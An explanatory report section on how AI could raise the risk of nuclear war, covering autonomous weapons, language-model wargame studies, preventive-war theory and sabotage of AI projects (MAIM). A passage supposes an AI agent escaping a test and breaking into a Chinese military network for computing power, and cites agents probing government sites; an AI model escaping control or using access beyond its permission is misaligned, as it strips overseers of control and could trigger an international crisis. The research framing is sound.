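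Iran had no nuclear weapons, but Russia and China do. In a war with either, the same pace would leave political leaders little time to consider how the enemy might interpret each strike. Governments can limit a war by acting, then pausing to let the other side respond. But a force that pauses while its enemy keeps finding targets will lose weapons, so commanders on both sides have a reason to keep attacking.

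Autonomous weapons could remove the pause altogether. For example, two navies might send drone boats into the same strait. One navy's boats are programmed to approach any vessel that follows them, and the other's to fire on any vessel that comes too close. Each rule looks defensive, but together they could start a battle that no officer chose. Neither navy could discover this in advance, because neither would show the other its software. For the same reason, Singer expects the first clash between opposing military AIs to come in a live confrontation.

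Some autonomous weapons carry little of this risk. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have had fully autonomous guns on their ships for years to shoot down approaching missiles. Those guns respond to one clear threat at short range. Weapons that can move towards an enemy, or choose among many kinds of target, are more likely to widen a war.

Singer also worries about boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They fly about as fast as ballistic missiles but can stay undetected for longer, and he estimates that they cut a leader's decision time from 15 to 30 minutes down to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them. These weapons already exist, though,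 so most of this danger would remain even if AI stopped improving.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear systems

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which strategists call entanglement. A radar may watch for both kinds of attack, a satellite may carry both kinds of orders, and some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. An attacker may destroy these systems only to win the conventional war, but the victim may think the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear forces.

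Targeting software could make this mistake more likely, because radars and command posts would rank high on any list of valuable targets. Planners could also use AI to recognise and avoid sites with a nuclear role, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. If a target list included 200 such sites and the software recognised 99% of them, it would still miss two, which could be as minor as a spare radio mast or as important as the main radar facing the attacker.

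States also hide which launchers carry nuclear warheads, so the attacker may have no reliable data to train the software on. The victim can't tell a targeting error from a deliberate choice, and knows only that it is losing its warning radars during a war. Russia didn't use nuclear weapons after losing some early-warning equipment to Ukrainian drones, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

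### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In the fighting of May 2025, India struck bases with suspected nuclear missions, and Pakistan says it had under a minute to identify an incoming cruise missile. These dangers would mostly exist without advanced AI. The bases had both conventional and suspected nuclear roles because of how Pakistan organises its forces, and the warning was short because the two countries are neighbours. AI could add to the danger in a future conflict if it helped India strike more bases faster, or if Pakistan relied on software to identify the missile. Reliable software would make a mistaken launch less likely, but conventional and nuclear versions of the same missile can look identical in flight.

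AI already has a clearer role in propaganda. Singer reports that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or sound) have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He says American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, but he doesn't link this to any decision in May 2025. Chinese wargames have also included ways for military AIs to distort each other's picture of a battle.

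A fake video is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, because radar would show no incoming missiles. But it could help create the kind of crisis in which leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. For example, footage of an invented massacre could make it politically hard to back down, and a forged report of an enemy nuclear alert could lead a government to raise its own alert level. Leaders who have learned to expect forgeries may also ignore a genuine offer to de-escalate.

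### Early simulations of AI advice

Researchers use simulated games to study how a language model might advise a president in a nuclear crisis, because they can't observe a real case. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. Copies of the same model played all eight, and each day every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started each simulation with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Most models escalated even from the neutral start, often suddenly, and tended to enter arms races, though nuclear attacks were rare.

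*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises another experiment from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts. The experts worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the game offered no nuclear options. The models' answers changed with the details of the scenario and could be more aggressive than the experts'. The models in both experiments are now several generations old.

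### The King's College London games

In February 2026, newspapers reported that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads (1,944 to 347) but a smaller army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

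On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a first strike. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

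The table shows how far each model went in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that meant giving ground, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

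GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and never beat another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won three quarters of them. Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with.

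The 95% figure also depends on how he counted. His scale places threats against cities above tactical nuclear use, and he counts everything from tactical use upwards as nuclear use. A game in which a side threatened cities without firing a nuclear weapon could therefore be included.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, however many people would have died. A threat against cities had its full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. These rules make the frequent nuclear use less surprising.

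Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it in the first-strike scenario. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and the game raised it to all-out war to simulate an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, objects that the 46 accidents in the games could only make an action more extreme. The two accidental wars aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 would have advised all-out war, though the rule has a purpose, since real accidents can escalate a crisis.

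### Why a cautious model can still reach nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions instead of having them play whole games. Their 151 situations covered escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country in charge and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation situations, the options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force.

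Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from counting choices in one study and games in the other. If each choice has an independent chance $q$ of being nuclear use, the chance that it happens at least once in $n$ choices is

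$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The King's College games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would include it. Differences in scoring, scenarios and model versions probably account for much of the remaining difference in results. Small chances also add up when models give real advice. A staff that consults a model hundreds of times in a crisis may get an extreme answer even if the model is nearly always cautious.

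The models were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Answers also varied widely by country. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The models sometimes reasoned from a country's real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so the difference isn't necessarily prejudice. Gemini declined to escalate in a crisis more often than any other model, but it refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time.

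### How much the prompt matters

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated the experiment of Rivera and colleagues, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and only the neutral starting scenario. Each version was run ten times. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

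Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. If a few dozen words can make a model more cautious, other words could presumably make it more aggressive, and officers ordered to find a way to win might write such words without intending that effect.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent couldn't retaliate, with 30 runs of each version. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the added instruction was to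 reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

These rates don't predict what the models would recommend in a real crisis, because launching was the surest way to win the game and the prompt never mentioned victims. But an instruction unrelated to war raised the rate from 40% to 93%, and a military user would have no reason to expect that effect.

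### What games without real stakes can show

Simulations can expose unstable advice and help compare instructions before anyone relies on a system, but they can't show how often a real leader would receive dangerous advice or act on it. A model faces no real consequences in a simulation, and it may be instructed that only winning counts. The list of options also affects its answers. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every listed option, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and their alternatives generally combined listed options or added conditions to them.

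People also take risks in games that they might not take in office, so a fair comparison would have people and models play the same game. The King's College study had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Payne suggests models may lack the fear that helped restrain leaders in 1962. He also says human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since there have been few nuclear crises and the world may have been lucky in them.

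For these reasons, none of the percentages can be used directly in an estimate of AI's share of nuclear risk. Anyone making that estimate would also need to know how often leaders consult such systems and how much the answers change their decisions. If Singer is right that leaders won't follow a machine against their own judgement, even frequent bad advice might have little direct effect.

### How AI could change people's reasoning

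A leader could absorb an AI model's assumptions without following its advice. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to change how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

Keay thinks the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation because they are too abstract. In his own simulations, he provides a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint. He runs hundreds of these simulations, with scenarios that include a war over Taiwan in 2030. In them, nuclear use tends to begin when one side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when the state is about to collapse. The nuclear attacks usually stay limited, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

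He uses the simulations to explore how a war might unfold, not to predict it, and reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most likely. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the model's source material included lessons from wargames, just as agreement between two warning systems is weaker evidence when they share a data feed.

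If Keay is right about AI's influence, the simulation results that leaders see could matter a great deal. A leader who has studied hundreds of simulated wars in which nuclear use stayed limited might be more willing to order a limited strike, while one who has studied hundreds in which cities were destroyed might look harder for a way out. Helping to find a way out is one way AI could calm a crisis. Nobody can check these simulations against a real war between nuclear-armed states, so the choice of model and source material could shift a government's judgement without anyone noticing. Jensen and colleagues raise the related concern that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal.

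### When an agent's intrusion looks like an attack

An AI agent could also cause a crisis that no government intended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026). Probing a website is far from breaking into a nuclear command network. The company could explain the probing to its own government, but an intrusion into another country's military network would be much harder to explain.

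Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese military network in search of computing power. Chinese officials would see a skilled intrusion from American servers and have little reason to believe an explanation that it was an accident, since a government caught spying might say the same. The company might not yet know what its agent had done, so Washington could honestly deny any American role and be wrong. Investigators might have weeks to work out what had happened in peacetime, but only hours during a war over Taiwan, when an intrusion into a network that carried nuclear warnings could look like preparation for a first strike.

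A military AI agent could cause the same problem without escaping. If officers told it to map a conventional network and it followed a connection into a nuclear one, their government would be responsible for an intrusion it hadn't ordered. Most of the risk from such agents should count toward AI's share of the total, because it depends on systems that can break into networks and act for long periods without supervision.

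On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a broader dialogue on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). One government could use the channel to warn the other about a runaway agent, explain how to recognise it and help shut it down. The warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the other government found the intrusion and included technical details it could check. An assurance without such details would prove little, because a state preparing an attack could send one too. The channel would also depend on companies discovering and reporting an escape within hours, and it links only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

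## Shifts in national power and the incentive to fight early

A government might deliberately start a war because it expects AI to make a rival so strong that fighting now looks better than facing that rival later. Nuclear weapons make such a war far less attractive. They deter it least when leaders believe they can keep the war limited, or when they expect AI to destroy their own ability to retaliate.

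### Why rational states fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do so. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war against state B over some territory, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 50% of the territory to A and 30% to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50% and 70%. Such a range exists under very broad conditions, however unequal the two states are. Fearon finds three reasons why rational governments might still fight.

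Private information is one reason states fight. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but it couldn't prove this to Russia without giving the plan away.

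In a commitment problem, both states would prefer a deal to war, but at least one can't credibly promise to keep it. Even if they understand each other's aims perfectly, the deal fails because no court or police force can hold a state to its word after the balance of power has changed.

The stakes may also be indivisible, as when two countries each want their own prince on a third country's throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually compensate each other with something else. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, adds that a state may decide one war would be cheaper than having to spend heavily every year to deter a rival.

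These conditions make war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Such a theory can therefore show how AI might raise the risk of war, but it can't predict whether a particular war will break out.

### The causes of war during rapid AI progress

In his essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's account to an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology changes much faster. He suggests that someone who knew nothing else might think a change this large is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. On average, that would increase the risk. If the yearly risk started at 0.5%, for example, it would become either 0.05% or 5%, and the average of those is about five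 times the starting risk.

He then argues that the risk would probably rise. States keep many promises today because they will deal with each other again and a victim can retaliate. A state that got far enough ahead might never face retaliation, so its rivals could decide to fight before it gained that lead. If new technology favoured attackers, even the leading state might strike to stop a weaker rival from developing something dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that also starts from Fearon, likewise puts most weight on commitment problems.

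Faster progress would also give states more secrets. A government with a new weapon might not be able to demonstrate it without helping its rivals copy or counter it, much as Japan couldn't reveal its plan. A rival might also wrongly believe it was about to fall hopelessly behind. Disputes over something that can't be divided remain less likely, but Cotton-Barratt imagines one state that refuses to let anyone build powerful AI and another that is determined to build it.

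Some of his causes don't require rational states:

- Leaders under stress could misread a situation that changes faster than they can understand it, with no similar case to learn from.
- A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without human supporters has less reason to avoid an unpopular war, and elected leaders may also come to think that voters no longer decide their future.
- National pride could rule out a settlement that would leave everyone better off, for example one that gives some sovereignty to an international body.

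The second of these causes is especially worrying because it weakens an assumption behind deterrence, that a leader who starts a nuclear war will end up worse off. Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate how likely any of the causes is to produce a war.

### When attacking now beats waiting

Fearon models preventive war as a choice by a declining state. Let $p_1$ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and $p_2$ its chance from next year onwards. The declining state gives next year's benefits a weight of $\delta$ compared with this year's, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. War costs it $c$, counted in years' worth of whatever is in dispute. Attacking now is rational if

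$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

The condition comes from comparing the declining state's payoffs from peace and from war. The most the rising state can offer this year is everything in dispute. From next year it will take as much as it can without provoking a war, and it can't credibly promise otherwise. If the declining state fights now, it has a $1 - p_1$ chance of winning everything for good.

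Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 90% in a year. The left side is 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31. If a war costs one year's worth of the stakes, the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks. But if the same change takes ten years, at four percentage points a year, the left side is negative every year (0.486 − 0.5 in the first) and the declining state never attacks, even if war costs it nothing. Each year, the rising state can offer the declining state enough to make up for the small loss of power that follows. In this model, war happens when power shifts too fast for compensation to keep up, so a large shift can still be peaceful if it is slow enough.

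(The formula assumes that the rising state never wants to demand more than everything. For very costly wars this fails, and with these numbers an attack stops paying once it costs more than four years' worth of the stakes.)

In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. Even if an American president sincerely promised never to attack China, Chinese leaders could therefore still worry about what the United States would demand after winning a race for AI.

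In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that American promises of restraint are especially hard to believe when AI is involved. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial compared with what it could gain with overwhelming power. American intentions could also change, because new leaders may take office and power may change the current ones. Patell and Guest also doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

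The rising state could instead give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. Cotton-Barratt's proposal to share the power that AI brings follows similar logic. Software is easier to share than provinces, but a rival would struggle to check whether the leader had kept a better version for itself.

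### What nuclear weapons change

A simpler, one-off version of the choice shows how nuclear weapons affect it. A declining state expects to get half the stakes if it fights now and a tenth if it waits. The values below are illustrative, with destruction counted as −1 in the last row.

| What its leaders expect | Value of fighting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional war that costs 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.1 | Fight |
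| Nuclear retaliation, which raises the cost to 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.1 | Wait |
| A 20% chance that a conventional war turns nuclear | 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16 | 0.1 | Fight |
| Nuclear retaliation if it fights, and a 50% chance of destruction if it waits | −0.4 | −0.45 | Fight |

The first two rows show why nuclear weapons suppress preventive war. These weapons also make waiting more attractive than the table suggests, because a declining state that keeps its arsenal can refuse demands that threaten its survival, as Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger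 side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win.

The third row probably shows the most likely route to disaster. Leaders who would never choose a nuclear war might choose a limited one that could become nuclear. With these numbers, fighting is the better choice if they put the chance of nuclear escalation below about 29%. A cost of 0.9 is very low for a nuclear war. If a nuclear war cost ten times the stakes, leaders would accept only about a 2% chance of escalation, which is still a serious risk of catastrophe. Overconfident leaders may also underestimate that chance.

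The last row describes a state that expects AI to break its deterrent. Losing everything in dispute would leave it with zero, which is still better than the −0.4 it gets from a nuclear war. To prefer war, its leaders would have to fear something worse than a bad settlement, and in this row they would have to put the chance of destruction above about 45%. Patell and Guest think a government facing a threat to its country's survival could see nuclear escalation as a risk worth taking. But it would probably first try other options, such as building more weapons or adopting launch on warning.

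Advanced AI could therefore increase the incentive for preventive war without weakening anyone's deterrent, if leaders believe they can keep a war limited. If AI threatens the deterrent, leaders have much less reason to wait. These dangers are partly separate, so evidence that submarines will stay hidden would reduce the danger from a threatened deterrent more than the danger from leaders who expect a limited war.

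### The record of rising and declining powers

Historians have often found preventive motives behind major wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor's claim covers only one continent over 70 years. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves.

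The First World War supports Levy's view. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and a stronger Russia could have pursued policies in the Balkans that threatened to break up Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, nobody could have enforced the promise. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's rise made them more willing to risk a war, as in the third row of the table, and other causes helped bring the war about.

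In the best-known count, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Critics dispute how he chose the cases and whether the change in power caused the wars. The list may also overstate the danger, because rivalries that end in great wars are easier to remember than those that fade away. Both of his cases that began after 1945 ended without a war between the rivals.

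This fits the idea that nuclear weapons suppress preventive war, but two cases can't prove it. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a more striking case. Between 1989 and 1991 it lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broke up. Although it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, its leaders didn't attack the West to prevent this. But they never lost their deterrent, so the case is weak evidence of how a nuclear state would act if it expected to lose its own.

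### How large and fast an AI-driven shift could be

Even the direction of the shift is uncertain, and leaders can feel pressure to fight early only if they believe their own country is the one declining. In 2025, RAND published eight scenarios for AGI, summarised by Geopolitic.ro (2025). In one, centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In another, decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In a third, the world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction.

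The size of the shift is uncertain in all of these scenarios, but a simple calculation shows how much it depends on economic growth. Suppose two economies start out the same size and the follower grows 3% a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Leader's share of joint output after one year | Years until its share reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 33 |
| 20% | 54% | 14 |
| 100% | 66% | 3 |

If a state's chance of winning a war equalled its share of joint output, there would be no reason to attack in the first two cases under Fearon's 1995 model. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the leader's chance would have to rise above about 56% in the first year to create a reason, which would require growth above about 29% even if war cost nothing. Growth of 20% would be extraordinary by historical standards but would still leave time to adjust. This calculation leaves out sudden military breakthroughs, such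 as a reliable way to track submarines, which could change the balance without much economic growth.

Experts disagree about how soon AI could bring such changes. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, wrote in the same volume that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to put it to wide use. Both could be right, because AI can be capable of a task long before armed forces reorganise to use it.

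Fearon gives reasons for such a delay. AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a country would still have to build the factories, train the crews and settle thousands of disputes over money and authority. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as technology. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describing competition over AI as partly a marathon, in which a country's gains depend on how well it limits accidents, misuse and disruption.

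The case for gradual change is strong for factories and armies but weaker for software. A country could update its cyber weapons or satellite image analysis much faster than it could build ships. Patell and Guest also note that a small lead could grow if better AI speeds up the development of the next system. Gradual adoption doesn't remove the incentive to attack early if leaders expect the later stages to be rapid.

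### Beliefs about the coming shift

Katzke (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, a rival would have strong reasons to fight before losing the race. People who accept those assumptions therefore can't treat winning the race as safe, but the argument doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

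Fearon rejects the first one, at least against well-protected nuclear powers. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. China's leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company, or expect to copy American advances and use them better. In either case, they would have little reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty could make preventive action more urgent, or make leaders reluctant to take a huge risk over a danger they can't measure.

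Patell and Guest see this uncertainty as a reason for some optimism. An adversary may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If its leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, conditional on the ones before it, they would see a 12.5% chance of a threat to their country's survival, well below the 45% in the example above. A limited war might still tempt them, though.

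In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways AGI could lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to protect its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Either kind of attack might target only AI facilities, but a state that chose a wider war could face the same nuclear retaliation as in the example.

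In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a dilemma that follows from a RAND paper on preventive attack. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them would leave them unprepared. Experts who brief leaders could reduce this problem by also explaining why a large economic lead may not defeat a nuclear arsenal. This explanation would be less convincing to a government that already doubted whether its weapons would survive an attack.

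## Strikes on AI projects

A state that fears a rival's progress in AI could spy on, sabotage or bomb the rival's AI projects without intending a wider war. Leaders might be more willing to order a limited attack than a preventive war because it looks safer. Such an attack would lead to nuclear use only if the victim hit back hard and the fighting then got out of control. As of late 2026, no nuclear-armed government is publicly known to have threatened to attack a rival's AI projects out of fear of their progress. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked data centres and threatened a large AI site, but for other reasons.

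### Why a state might attack

The state that is behind has the more obvious motive to attack. It may fear that a rival with AGI could disarm it, as Goldstein and Salib describe, or force it to accept any demand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the AI might escape its owners' control, which would threaten their allies as much as their enemies. The leading state could also attack to stop others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash thought this more likely, perhaps because a state that already had AGI would have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation.

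In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists the targets an attacker could choose: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models, and people such as researchers and investors. The methods range from hacking and bribery to assassination and missiles. Some cost so little that an attacker might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed.

Nearly all the nuclear risk from such attacks counts towards AI's share, because hardly anyone would bomb a data centre to stop AGI if AI stayed at its late-2026 level. But Mueller points out that China and the United States might also attack each other's AI industries during a war over Taiwan, just to weaken the enemy. If that war would have turned nuclear anyway, none of its risk counts towards AI's share.

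### From espionage to nuclear use

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a ladder of increasingly severe attacks on AI projects, from espionage through secret sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. The table adds the final steps leading to nuclear use and the conditions needed for escalation to continue.

| Step | What would have to be true for the next step |
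|---|---|
| Spies report that a rival is close to AGI | Leaders believe the report and see AGI as a serious threat |
| Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of a model | The sabotage fails or gains too little time |
| Hackers openly disable cooling or power | The project recovers, and the attacker still prefers force to a deal |
| Missiles, drones or bombers hit data centres | The victim retaliates against the attacker's territory or forces |
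| The two states fight a conventional war | One side fears defeat, or fears for its nuclear forces |
| One side uses nuclear weapons | |

Early steps such as sabotage have often stopped short of war. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. An AI project may not notice sabotage, since training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and may not know whom to blame if it does. Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes sabotage more tempting.

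An open cyberattack is riskier because data centres share power supplies with cities and military bases. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance which ones.

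Physical strikes between China and the United States would be far more dangerous. Most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from China, so China would need long-range missiles, saboteurs already in the country, or submarines close to the coast. American sensors would detect the missiles but not whether their warheads were nuclear. American bombers attacking a Chinese data centre might first have to destroy air-defence radars that also protect China's missile forces. Either attack could set off a nuclear false alarm before it damaged a data centre.

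A state could also skip most of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Multiplying a separate guess for each step usually gives a very small number, but the steps are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that in one AGI race out of ten, the lagging state's leaders believe its survival is at stake.

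| | Leaders who fear for survival (1 race in 10) | Other leaders (9 races in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike on data centres | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of war after a strike | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of nuclear use in that war | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of all three | 5% | 0.02% |

The overall chance is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.02%, or about 0.52%. Averaging each row first and then multiplying the averages (6.8%, 23% and 6.5%) would give about 0.1%, one fifth of the correct figure, because leaders desperate enough to order a strike are also the most likely to keep fighting after it. In this example, frightened leaders account for about 97% of the risk, so what leaders believe about AGI matters more than the average chance at any step.

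### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded the AI company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, can expect its rivals to disable the project. Governments that know this have little reason to make such a bid.

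The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has the dangerous system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could reach an agreement they could verify.

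Hendrycks and colleagues consider this partly a description of what states would do anyway and partly a proposal for making it safer. Sabotage has to be possible, which they think it is, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security. Rivals also need to be able to see what a project is doing. To keep attacks limited, the proposal asks states to:

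- agree on which kinds of sabotage are mild and which are severe, so that a minor attack doesn't look like the start of a war
- discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate
- build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people
- avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation
- let others verify what they are doing, for example through inspections of data centres assisted by AI.

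Under the proposal, a government would therefore have to leave its most valuable technology open to attack. It would accept this only if it feared its rival's project more than it valued the chance of winning.

### Red lines and hidden progress

Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. AI capabilities grow gradually, and no single step separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence, accepts much of the proposal's account of the rivalry but argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

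Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line. They use the term for AI systems designing their successors without human involvement, as opposed to helping human researchers. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. No country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although Washington has never said precisely how it would respond.

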